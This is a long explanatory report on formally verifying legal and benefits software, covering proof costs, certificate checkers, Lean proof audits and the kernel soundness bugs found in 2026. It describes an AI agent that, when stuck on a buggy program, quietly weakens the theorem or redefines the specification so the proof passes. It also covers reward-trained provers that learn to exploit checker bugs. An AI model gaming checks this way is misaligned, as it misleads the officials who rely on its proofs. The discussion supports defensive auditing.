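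The women's benefit varied widely from month to month, and they lost money overall. Some claimants can earn a set amount, called the work allowance, before their benefit falls. For example, a claimant might earn 1,000 pounds, have an allowance of 200 pounds and lose 63 pence of benefit for each pound earned above it.

| | Reduction in month 1 | Reduction in month 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
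| One wage in each month | £504 | £504 | £1,008 |
| Both wages in month 1 | £1,134 | £0 | £1,134 |

If her full benefit is at least 1,134 pounds a month, the claimant loses 126 pounds because her employer paid her a day or two early. She had no wage in month 2, so she could not use her allowance that month.

The High Court had thought the regulation, properly read, did not require this result. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that wages counted in the period in which they arrived. It still ruled for the women, because the minister had acted irrationally in not making an exception for this problem. The government changed the regulations later that year.

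Here a proof would have certified that the program followed the regulation, and on the Court of Appeal's reading the specification would have been faithful to the regulation too, whereas in Robodebt the specification departed from the statute. Comparing the program with the regulation, or having two teams formalise the regulation, could not have shown that the rule itself was unlawful. Testing a consequence that the rule was expected to have might have shown it. Anyone who tried to prove that moving a payday by one day leaves the two-month total unchanged would have found the counterexample in the table above.

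### A limit in principle

Guintchev and colleagues hold that mathematics can't settle whether a specification matches an intention. They compare this to ordinary law, where nobody can be certain that a law fully reflects our sense of fairness. The people who build tools for testing specifications mostly accept this. Lahiri writes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and Feng calls the question inherently non-formal. The tool builders differ mainly in emphasis, since they think tools can find most of the errors with reasonable effort.

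Brun and colleagues go further and imagine software that questions its users, writes the specification and then verifies the program against what the users intended, perhaps within five to ten years. The last step overstates what a proof can do, because the proof would still be about a specification, as the start of this section explains. They also concede that users don't always know exactly what they want. In the Sunday night case, the deeper difficulty seems to be that the legislator may never have had an intention for a tool to discover, although a good counterexample can at least make somebody form one.

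Part of the remaining uncertainty can be quantified. If an authority draws 3,000 decided files at random and the specification agrees with all of them, it can be 95 per cent confident that the specification disagrees with its officials' decisions in at most about one case in a thousand. For an authority that makes a million decisions a year, that still allows about a thousand disagreements. A larger sample would lower this limit, but not to zero. The test also measures only agreement with officials. Officials who applied the Universal Credit regulation as the Court of Appeal read it would have reached the same result as the program whenever wages were paid early, so no sample of their decisions, however large, would have revealed the problem.

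## Producing the proof and what it costs

Once an authority has chosen `legal` as its specification, someone has to check that the program that will judge drivers follows it. A full proof, like that of `check_correct`, does this once, for all possible inputs. With less work, developers can prove properties of a short, readable version of the program, called a model, then run the model and the production code on millions of random inputs and look for disagreements. Alternatively, the production program can issue a certificate with each result, so that only the program that checks certificates needs a proof.

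### A time library with a full proof

Tachograph software has to convert between calendar times and timestamps, which count the seconds since 1 January 1970. In *UTC Time, Formally Verified* (2022), de Almeida Borges, González Bedmar and colleagues describe FV Time, a library for these conversions that they proved correct in Rocq. Unlike most time libraries, it includes leap seconds. Five of the six authors were affiliated with both the University of Barcelona and Formal Vindications, a firm that makes legal software for road transport.

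The developers wrote several versions of the conversions. In *FVTime*, Borges, Casals and colleagues explain that the specification uses Rocq's ordinary whole numbers and favours readability over speed. A faster version uses formulas inspired by the programmer Howard Hinnant, which exploit the 400-year cycle of the Gregorian calendar. They start each year on 1 March, so the leap day comes last and can't shift any other date in that year. For still more speed, the developers replaced the whole numbers with integers of limited size that a processor handles directly.

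That replacement needs its own proof. Rocq's `nat` has no maximum, but a machine integer wraps round to the other end of its range when it passes its maximum. The developers therefore proved that the same lemmas hold within the range of the machine integers. *FormalV 1.0.0 released* describes tactics they also wrote to prove a statement about up to three bounded variables by trying every case. For example, a claim about every month from 1 to 12 and every day from 1 to 31 has 372 cases.

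An auditor can read the slow version and ignore the fast ones. She must still trust the kernel and whatever turns the proved functions into a running program. She also has to check how other programs use the library. Months differ in length, so adding a month and then subtracting it may not give the original date. The library offers both this conventional addition and another kind that obeys the usual laws of arithmetic. A program that uses the wrong one for a legal deadline will be wrong even though both kinds have proofs.

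In *UB researchers design an error-free software* (2020), the University of Barcelona called the library "infallible" and expected tachographs to use it. The announcement doesn't include the number of bugs the proof exposed. The cost is also unclear, because the announcement lists the project's budget as "2,200,00 euros", which could mean 220,000 or 2.2 million.

### A model of Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for writing rules, called policies, about who may do what in an application. A policy can permit an action, such as an owner editing their list, or forbid one, such as an intern creating a list. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

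*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a production program of 15,693 lines written in Rust and a model of 1,673 lines written in Lean. The model leaves out the parser, which reads the text of a policy, and also optimisations and detailed error messages. People have to read the model because it serves as the specification.

The developers proved seven properties of the model. Some are simple, such as that the order of the policies makes no difference. The hardest concerns the validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them. Evaluating a policy it accepts must never produce a type error, such as testing whether one user is less than another. Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error, so a forbid policy with a misspelt attribute would stop forbidding, much as `article6_1_min` passes a damaged record.

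Amazon runs each test for six hours a day to compare the model with the Rust code. Purely random policies would mostly refer to things that don't exist, so both programs would do little except report errors. The test generator therefore creates a consistent set of data first, then policies and requests that fit it. Even so, in a typical run 35.5 per cent of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7 per cent.

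People who rely on Cedar have to trust that such inputs would reveal any disagreement that matters. That would be reasonable for the planted `540 <= d` bug, which a million random weeks would expose with a probability of about 92 per cent. But Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that Cedar's random tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generator was very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed text that it didn't produce systematically, and three were in functions that the tests didn't cover.

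Disselkoen and colleagues also explain why they didn't choose a full proof. The tools for proving Rust code directly could not handle much of its standard library and sometimes struggled with large programs. Another option was to deploy the Lean program itself, which Lean can translate into C. The Lean authorizer was faster in tests, taking 6 microseconds per request compared with 10 for the Rust one. But few programmers know Lean, and when something failed they might have had to trace the fault through machine-generated C. The tools for Rust may have improved since then. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* cites a 2026 paper on scaling up the verification of cryptographic software with one of them, Aeneas.

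### Certificates for vote counts

The single transferable vote (STV) is a method of electing several people at once, and the count is complicated enough for software to get wrong. *Verified Certificate Checking for Counting Votes* (Ghale, Pattinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that errors in New South Wales's counting software probably gave at least one seat to the wrong candidate.

Voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat, and their surplus votes pass to the next candidate on each ballot at a reduced weight. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and their votes pass on too. Ghale and colleagues give an example with five voters, two seats and a quota of 8/3.

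| Stage | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First preferences | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After A wins a seat and the surplus moves on | elected | 1 1/9 | 1 2/9 |
| After B drops out | elected | out | elected |

A has 1/3 of a vote more than the quota. Dividing this surplus among A's three ballots gives each a weight of 1/9. One ballot goes to B and two go to C, so B has the fewest votes and drops out.

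The certificate for a count records every such stage, including the ballots in each candidate's pile. A checker then tests whether the counting rules permit each step from one stage to the next. Ghale and colleagues wrote their checker in HOL4, a proof assistant, and proved that it accepts a certificate exactly when every step follows the rules. They used a verified compiler to extend the proof to the checker's machine code.

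The program that counts the votes needs no proof, and its owner can keep it secret. A bug in it may leave the authority without a valid certificate, but the checker won't accept a count that breaks the rules. Certificates also handle ties well. If two candidates tie for last place, either may drop out, so two correct counting programs could reach different results. The certificate records which candidate dropped out, and the checker tests only whether the rules allowed it.

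Ghale and colleagues tested the checker on six counts from the 2008 and 2012 elections in the Australian Capital Territory, each with 60,000 to 92,000 ballots. Each check took between 75 and 329 seconds. They then wrote an unverified counting program and checked its certificates for the same elections. Its winners were correct, but the checker rejected two of the six certificates because of a subtle error in how the program eliminated candidates. Comparing the winners with the official results would not have revealed this error. Checking time could be a problem for very large elections, since doubling the number of ballots from 200,000 to 400,000 more than quadrupled it.

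The checker takes the quota, the number of seats and the ballots from the certificate, so an observer must compare these with the official ones herself. If the certificate in the example gave the quota as 3, A would have no surplus, B and C would tie on one vote each, and the rules would allow C to drop out. The checker could then accept a count that elects B. *Verified Verifiers for Verifying Elections* (2019) applies the idea of a proved checker to elections that use cryptography.

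A full proof of an STV program is also possible, but it requires a specification of a correct result. *Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny* (2025) gives one for a program that returns two lists, one of candidates who reached the quota and one of those who took the remaining seats. Together the lists must fill every seat, and everyone on the first list must have reached the quota and appear on some ballot. As printed, the specification does not restrict who may be on the second list, so a program that left the first list empty and gave every seat to the same person would satisfy it. Ghale and colleagues avoid this weakness by specifying every step of the count.

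Certificates add little for a fixed list of daily totals, because `legal` is already about as simple as any checker. They would help with the generous reading of the Sunday night shift, which lets each such shift count in either week. The certificate for a legal record can be an allocation of shifts to weeks that makes every week legal. For an illegal record, it can be a run of weeks with too many long shifts, such as nine in four weeks. Such a run exists whenever no allocation works, so the program can supply a certificate for either answer, and the driver can check it by adding up a few numbers.

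### How many bugs proving exposes

Guintchev and colleagues say that people typically find many bugs while working on a proof, but they give no figures. Disselkoen and colleagues report that attempts at proof exposed 4 bugs in Cedar, all in the validator, while random testing exposed 21 in various parts of the system. The validator proofs run to 4,686 lines, so they exposed about one bug per 1,200 lines. The proofs about the other components apparently exposed none.

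This comparison slightly understates how useful proof is for finding bugs. Eight of the 21 bugs were in the parser and the formatter, which had no model to prove anything about. Ten were mismatches between the model and the Rust code, which a proof about the model alone can't reveal. The other three violated the validator's main property, and testing found them before the developers had finished proving that property.

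The proof also exposed a bug that testing had missed, which made the validator run forever on certain inputs. It came to light because Lean requires a proof that a recursive function always stops. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* explains, using a tax program as an example, that no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop, and that better AI can't change this. Proof assistants avoid the problem by requiring the author to show why the function stops. For `check`, this is obvious because each call works on a shorter list.

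Not all ten disagreements came from errors in the Rust code. In one case, the model rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two programs measured the length of a text differently. There are several defensible ways to count characters, and nobody had settled which to use, as can happen when two teams formalise the same law. The developers dropped the feature because it would confuse users.

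"Many bugs" therefore seems too strong for a system that people also test thoroughly. Proof seems most useful for rare bugs, like the endless loop or the weeks with several days of exactly 540 minutes. These figures come from people who mostly worked for Amazon, but outsiders can examine them because the model, code and tests are public.

### What a proof costs

Brun and colleagues report that CompCert, the verified C compiler, took roughly 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of code. Very small programs can need far more proof per line. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) describes a routine of 16 machine instructions that copies a large number from one place in memory to another. The proof that it copies correctly, and that its running time doesn't reveal secret data, takes 277 lines.

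| What people proved | Lines of program | Lines of proof | Proof per line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompCert | 42,000 | 100,000 | 2.4 |
| Cedar model, evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 0.4 |
| Cedar model, validator | 532 | 4,686 | 8.8 |
| Copying routine | 16 instructions | 277 | 17.3 |

The two parts of Cedar show that the effort a proof takes depends more on the theorem than on the length of the program. The theorem that a forbid policy always overrides permit policies follows almost directly from the few lines of code that make the decision. The theorem about the validator must cover every kind of expression a policy can contain and everything that could go wrong when Cedar evaluates it.

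Using a model greatly reduced the amount of proof Amazon had to write. Cedar's evaluator, authorizer and validator have 11,579 lines of Rust. At CompCert's ratio, a full proof would have needed nearly 28,000 lines, about five times as many as the developers wrote. This estimate is rough because CompCert is a compiler, which is a different kind of program. Testing also required a lot of code. Cedar has 20,458 lines of Rust tests, more than three times the length of its proofs.

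The number of lines is also a poor measure of effort, because a single line of proof can take a specialist an afternoon. Specialists are also scarce. Brun and colleagues observe that even the team for Amazon's storage service, S3, has verified only critical components of the design. An authority should expect the cost to depend more on the salaries of a few specialists than on the number of lines.

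### When the code or the law changes

If a programmer rewrites `check` to run faster, someone has to repair its full proof. With a model, the proofs don't change, and the developers only repeat the random tests. With certificates, an authority can replace the entire program, or its supplier, and keep the same checker. An authority that expects to change software often has good reason to prefer certificates wherever a result has a simple justification.

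A change in the law affects the specification, whichever arrangement the authority has chosen. Some amendments need no new proof if the developers plan for them. Let `check_gen` be the program `check` with the variables `long`, `cap` and `most` in place of 540, 600 and 2. The theorem is then:

```
Theorem check_gen_correct : forall long cap most w,
  check_gen long cap most 0 w =
    all (fun d => d <= cap) w
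    && (count (fun d => long < d) w <= most).
```

If the legislator lowers the daily limit from nine hours to eight, an official changes one number and the theorem still applies. But if an amendment forbids two long days in a row, the program has to track whether the previous day was long, and the lemma `check_from` needs another variable for this. Most cases of the old proof will fail, although whoever writes the new one can use them as a guide.

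Ghale and colleagues limited such damage by keeping each counting rule separate. The Australian Senate's version of STV, for example, transfers surplus votes at a different point in the count, which they say requires changing one part of the transfer rule and adding a few new proofs.

Amendments can also have unintended effects. *Cedar* (2024) describes a verified program that translates policies into logical formulas. A solver can then search for a request that the old policies allow and the new ones deny, or the reverse. If no such request exists, the amendment changes no decisions. For Article 6(1), a similar tool could show the legislator a driver's week that is legal now but would be illegal under the amendment.

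Proofs need upkeep even when neither the code nor the law changes. Rocq's package index lists a version of FV Time that works only with Rocq 9.0 and version 2.5 of Mathematical Components, the library its proofs depend on. Whenever a new version of either appears, someone has to rerun the proofs and repair any that break. The old proofs remain valid with the old tools, so an authority can postpone this work, but it must then keep those tools running. If nothing breaks, rechecking is quick. Lean checks all of Cedar's proofs and compiles its models in about three minutes.

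### Proofs written by AI

AI systems could considerably change the effort of producing a proof, because a proof assistant checks every attempt immediately and reliably. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes an interface that lets an AI agent query Lean for the remaining goals and any errors. The agent can abandon a failed argument and try another as often as its budget allows. Other recent work on proving software with AI includes *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) and *ProofCoder* (2026).

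In the tests by Yang, Li and colleagues described in the previous section, however, the best AI prover failed on most of the specifications that human experts had written. Proving a whole program is a different task, so this result is only a rough guide to what agents can do with decision software.

If a supplier claims to do much better, an authority can ask for the finished proof and run the checker itself instead of trusting the claim. A high score on the supplier's own benchmark is not enough, because the authority needs a proof of the program it is buying.

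Full proofs would be more attractive if they took less work, but Amazon would still have reasons to choose a model. For example, someone would still have to debug the C code that Lean generates. Agents can also write certificate checkers and prove them correct, as they do in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*.

Because the kernel checks every proof, it matters little who wrote it. A proof that an agent found after ten thousand failed attempts is as good as any other, unless it passes only because of a soundness bug. An agent that tries enough variations might find such a bug.

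The statement is another matter. Suppose an agent has to prove the faulty program, the one with `540 <= d`, and gets stuck at 540. It might deliver this instead:

```
Theorem check_correct_ae : forall w,
  all (fun d => d != 540) w -> check 0 w = legal w.
```

The theorem is true, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The added condition, which looks like a technicality, excludes every week with a day of exactly nine hours, and those are the only weeks in which the bug can do harm. The agent could also have changed the definition of `legal` without changing the text of the theorem.

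A person could do either of these things too. But a person who wrote the proof would have spent hours finding out why it failed at 540, and could have told the authority. When an agent does the work, people may see only the final, successful attempt. If the same system also wrote the program and the specification, all three can contain the same misreading of Article 6(1) without any proof failing. The authority also can't count on somebody noticing later, since Brun and colleagues cite research in which people often chose to use incorrect machine-generated code.

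The authority should therefore keep the theorem and every definition it depends on in files that the agent can't edit. It should also require a record of each change the agent made to the program to finish the proof. In the example, the record would contain a change from `540 <= d` to `540 < d`, and an official who saw it could ask whether the old program had already fined anyone.

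## Checking the proof when the checker may be wrong

Keeping the theorem in files that an AI agent can't edit stops the agent from changing the theorem, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept the proof. How much checking that takes depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, whose writers want a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose writers try to mislead people or exploit bugs. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This makes sense even if the AI system intends no deception, since one of its many attempts may pass only because of a soundness bug.

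### Auditing a proof

The following audit is for a proof from an outside supplier or an AI system. The commands are Lean's.

| Step | Tool | What it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the theorem and every definition it uses | A person | A true theorem about the wrong thing |
| List the axioms and unfinished steps | `#print axioms` | Gaps, added axioms, reliance on compiled code |
| Rebuild everything from source, in a sandbox | `lake build` | Compiled files that don't match the source |
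| Compare the theorem with the authority's own copy | comparator | Altered definitions |
| Export the proof and recheck it with several current checkers | `lake check --paranoid` | Tricks that bypass the kernel, and bugs in a single checker |

No tool can replace reading the theorem and its definitions. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by a pseudonymous auditor called Sonny, presents seven tiny Lean files that all built successfully. Five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposed two of these false proofs, and rechecking exposed one that had skipped the kernel. The other three false proofs passed every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel, because they had changed what the symbols meant. A supplier could do the same to the tachograph theorem by redefining the function that counts long days so that it ignores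 Sunday.

To list the axioms a proof depends on, the auditor types `#print axioms check_correct`. Lean proofs normally depend on up to three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. If the list contains `sorryAx`, somebody has left a step unproved, in this proof or in a result it uses. Any other axiom needs an explanation. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Jason Rute reckons that every additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. In Rocq the command is `Print Assumptions check_correct`, and for the tachograph program it should report no axioms.

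The check marks an editor shows beside a finished theorem are much weaker evidence, since they appear even when an earlier result has a gap. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them next to a nonsensical proof in Lean 4.33.1. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and the kernel's rules were sound.

Rebuilding from source is itself risky, because Lean tactics are programs that can do anything on the computer that runs them. A hostile proof could alter the authority's copy of the theorem while it builds. The auditor should therefore write down the theorem before opening the supplier's files. For the tachograph, her file might be:

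```
import Tachograph.Legal

def check (k : Nat) (w : List Nat) : Bool := sorry
theorem check_correct : ∀ w, check 0 w = legal w := sorry
```

The first line loads the authority's definition of `legal`. The symbol `∀` means "for every", and `sorry` marks what the supplier has to fill in. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the comparator tool builds this file and the supplier's file in a sandbox, which limits what their code can touch, and exports both. It then compares every definition that the theorem's statement uses, checks the axioms against a permitted list, and runs the proof through the kernel. The independent checker, nanoda, is off in the example settings, so the auditor has to switch it on.

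Leaving a definition to the supplier is often dangerous, and the tool's documentation requires an additional check by a person or another program each time. Leaving `check` open is acceptable here because the theorem fixes its answer for every list when the counter starts at zero. If the authority had left `legal` open instead, the supplier could have defined it as `check 0`. The theorem would then state only that the program equals itself, and every tool in the table would accept it.

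### Proofs that rely on compiled code

Some proofs depend on a long calculation. Suppose a supplier has a list called `sample` with a million recorded weeks and wants to prove that the program handles them all correctly:

```
theorem sample_ok :
  sample.all (fun w => check 0 w == legal w) = true := by native_decide
```

Lean's `decide` tactic could have the kernel carry out the calculation itself, though slowly. The `native_decide` tactic instead compiles the functions into machine code, runs that code and accepts the answer, so the auditor also has to trust the compiler, which is far larger than the kernel.

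Lean also lets a programmer attach a faster replacement to a function, for use only in compiled code, without proving that it gives the same answers. If `check` contains the planted bug, `540 <= d`, the supplier can attach a replacement without the bug. The compiled code will then give the right answer for the week 540, 540, 540, and `sample_ok` will pass although it is false. The kernel's evaluation of that week contradicts the theorem, so the supplier could combine that result with the theorem to prove False.

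An auditor should refuse proofs that rely on Lean's compiler, because external checkers have no access to the compiler and can't verify them. An auditor can identify these proofs from their list of axioms. Older versions of Lean list an axiom named `Lean.trustCompiler`, and since version 4.29.0 Lean lists a separate axiom for each compiled calculation.

Large calculations are harder to do without compiled code. In *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, Mian and Siddique (2026) prove without it that no three consecutive numbers below 10¹⁴ are all powerful. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 and 9. A single kernel calculation took 12.6 seconds up to 10⁸ but ran into memory problems at 10⁹, so they split the work into 3,524 pieces, which took about 46 hours of processor time. Ordinary programs have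 searched up to 10²², a hundred million times further, but readers have to trust those programs. Mian and Siddique also run a script, which an authority could copy, that rejects any version of the proof with compiled calculations, unfinished steps or additional axioms.

In another Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025), Mirek Olšák thinks `native_decide` should eventually become trustworthy, for example once somebody has verified the compiler. For now, an authority loses little by refusing it, because the proof of `check_correct` needs no long calculation.

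### Bugs that AI systems found in 2026

Even a perfect audit relies on a kernel to check the proof, and in 2026 people working with AI systems found many ways to make kernels accept false proofs. In March, Tristan Stérin reported seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, a Lean checker written in Lean. He found none in Lean's official kernel. He worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and had tips from experts, so we can't infer from this what the model could have found alone. We also can't use the counts to rank the checkers, since they depend on where someone looks and for how long. His failure to find a proof of False in Lean's kernel turned out to be weak evidence that none existed.

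On 22 July the developers released a fix for a soundness bug in that kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use the bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where easier attacks already existed. The bug did not affect Comparator, which keeps such code away from the kernel.

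Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Kumar's disproof had no unfinished steps and passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda.

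De Moura, who created Lean and is chief architect of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it, explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean's kernel did not check one part of certain complicated data types. Nanoda checked that part but skipped a different check elsewhere. The proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted into the part that Lean did not check. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. The bug worked even against comparator.

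Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, and Kumar's proof had passed only an older version. An auditor with an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof while Lean's kernel still accepted it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. Another patch with kernel fixes came out on 21 August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) urged all users of earlier versions to install it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, describes three more ways to prove False. Selsam had reported all three using OpenAI's internal models.

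| Fault | Would a recheck have helped? |
| --- | --- |
| Hulin's bug, fixed 22 July | Yes, with comparator |
| Collatz bug, fixed 28 July | Yes, with a current version of nanoda |
| Selsam's first group, fixed by 1 August | Yes, nanoda caught them all |
| Stored answers that depended on the order of earlier queries, fixed in 4.34.0 | Yes, nanoda caught both known exploits |
| A missing test in the kernel, fixed in 4.34.0 | Not with nanoda, which accepted the false proof too |
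| A memory fault in the software that runs the kernel, fixed in 4.34.0 | Yes, with any checker that doesn't run on that software |

According to the release notes for 4.34.0, all three of its faults need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source and not for people who only check their own work. The other cases are similar. To exploit the Collatz bug, for example, someone had to send a malformed definition directly to the kernel, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source code would have rejected it. A programmer who types `540 <= d` by mistake and then works honestly on the proof will not trigger a bug like this by accident.

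Developers can train an AI model to write proofs by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts one. A model that found a way to prove False would be able to earn the reward on every problem, including the impossible ones. A participant in a May 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) pointed out that such training encourages models to break the checker, and that nobody would get a notification when they did. In December 2025, Rute wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far. People found and reported the 2026 bugs, so we can't use those reports to estimate how often a model has found such a bug without anyone noticing.

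De Moura rejects the suggestion to prevent these attacks by restricting what users can program in Lean. An attacker can write the stored proof files directly, without using Lean's ordinary commands, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

### Why the failure rates don't multiply

The error rates of two checkers can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. In that case, if each wrongly accepts one in a thousand invalid proofs, both will accept only one in a million.

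For honest mistakes this may be roughly right. But independence is an assumption, and the correct formula is

```
P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) * P(B fails, given that A fails)
```

The second factor can be close to 1 if the checkers have a common origin. Lean4lean also had the Collatz bug because its handling of these data types was translated from the official kernel, so rechecking with it would not have caught the error.

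Multiplying the two checkers' failure rates underestimates the risk from someone who searches for a failure, even if the programs have nothing in common. The rates describe proofs drawn at random, but an attacker can look for a weakness in each checker separately. An attacker who can only guess needs about a thousand attempts on average to find a weakness in the first checker and another thousand to find one in the second. If he can fit both weaknesses into one proof, as in the Collatz disproof, he needs about 2,000 attempts in total instead of a million. A third checker would raise the total to about 3,000, whereas multiplying the rates would give a billion.

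In practice the attack may be harder, since some weaknesses can't be combined and one checker may detect a trick that works on another. But nobody knows how often that happens, so we have no justified estimate to replace "one in a million".

ammkrn, under whose name nanoda appears, suggests picturing the checkers as overlapping circles. Each circle contains the faults of one checker, and a user of several checkers trusts that the area common to all of them is empty. Someone choosing a second checker should therefore prefer one by different people, in a different programming language, and not translated from the first. How few bugs it has on its own matters less.

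### Many kernels or a smaller one

De Moura concludes from the Collatz affair that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs. The Lean developers have since made such checking easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean 4.35.0 comes with four kernels besides the official one: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through all of them. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, instead of returning a wrong answer.

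Paulson, who created Isabelle, draws nearly the opposite lesson. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that kernels like Lean's contain too much. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its elements. For example, a `list nat` is either empty or a number in front of another list. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel takes such definitions directly and must decide which are safe. In Isabelle/HOL, a program outside the kernel constructs the type from simpler ingredients and proves that it behaves as expected. If that program has a bug, the construction fails and the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem. Paulson admits that building everything this way is very laborious. But the Collatz bug was in the kernel's treatment of inductive types, and he attributes several of Rocq's past bugs to recursive functions in its kernel.

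He also thinks that storing proofs for others to recheck wastes memory. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes in Selsam's first group. Selsam was looking for bugs, so this shows that an independent checker can stop an attacker, but not that one has ever saved an honest user from a false theorem.

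Paulson seems right about where bugs come from, and he concedes that Isabelle has had some too. For users who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have even smaller foundations. But an authority that receives a proof from a supplier needs a record it can check on its own computer. An LCF-style system normally keeps no such record, and it runs the supplier's programs alongside the kernel. Stored proofs are therefore worth the memory they use for this purpose. The two approaches are also compatible, and de Moura reports that Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean.

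### Kernels with their own proofs

A kernel is a program with a precise specification, so people can try to prove it correct. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. MetaRocq, a formal description of Rocq's logic written in Rocq, includes a checker with a correctness proof. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents lean4lean as the first complete checker for Lean 4 besides the official one. Carneiro is also working on a proof that lean4lean implements Lean's logic correctly. In July that proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug occurred. De Moura believes completing it would have exposed the bug. In October he expected the proof to take a few more months.

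Con-leche is further along. Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which all the accepted statements are true. False is not true in any model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False. The kernel is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

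The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Nobody can remove assumptions of this kind entirely, because of a result that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, it can't prove its own consistency.

Gödel constructed a statement G that is equivalent, within the system, to "G has no proof in this system". If G had a proof, the system could verify it and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G. The system is strong enough to express this reasoning, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G.

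A system's proof of its own consistency would be worth little in any case, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that. Con-leche's proof avoids the limit on such proofs by assuming that a set theory is consistent, and MetaRocq's does so by assuming that calculations in Rocq's logic always end.

Gödel's limit is a minor worry for someone who runs a benefits office. Mathematicians have examined these logics for a long time, and de Moura stresses that the Collatz bug was a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. A correctness proof can rule out programming mistakes in the kernel.

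The assurance is also partly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a false proof through, and the proof came from an AI system. Breitner's supervision makes this unlikely, and anyone can recheck the proof with nanoda. Con-leche also has to run as compiled code, so a fault in Lean's compiler could still make it accept something false. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron, and proved with Aeneas, a verification tool, that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers probably don't contain the same fault, so running both versions is a sensible precaution.

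### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude and published it as Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he considers it far too long for any human to check. The proof has 17,374,215 lines. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need more than sixteen years to read it.

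Nobody had reviewed the proof when Alpöge published it, so by the Lean manual's definition it needed the full audit, which it got. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three. Lean4lean also accepted it after Sutherland raised the step limit for five files. He confirmed that the theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann hypothesis. He also used the result to derive other statements known to be equivalent to it, which is a good test of whether the formal statement means what it should.

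The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all of the proof's arguments. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

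For now, belief in one of the most famous results in mathematics rests almost entirely on a few small programs and on people having read the statement. The evidence seems strong, because the checkers differ in language and authorship, and the kernels had just been through a summer of attacks. But the checking isn't completely independent, because Claude wrote con-leche as well as much of the proof. This makes nanoda's agreement particularly valuable. De Moura mentions another Lean project with more than 50 million lines, and warns that the current way of exporting and rechecking proofs will not handle the sizes people now propose.

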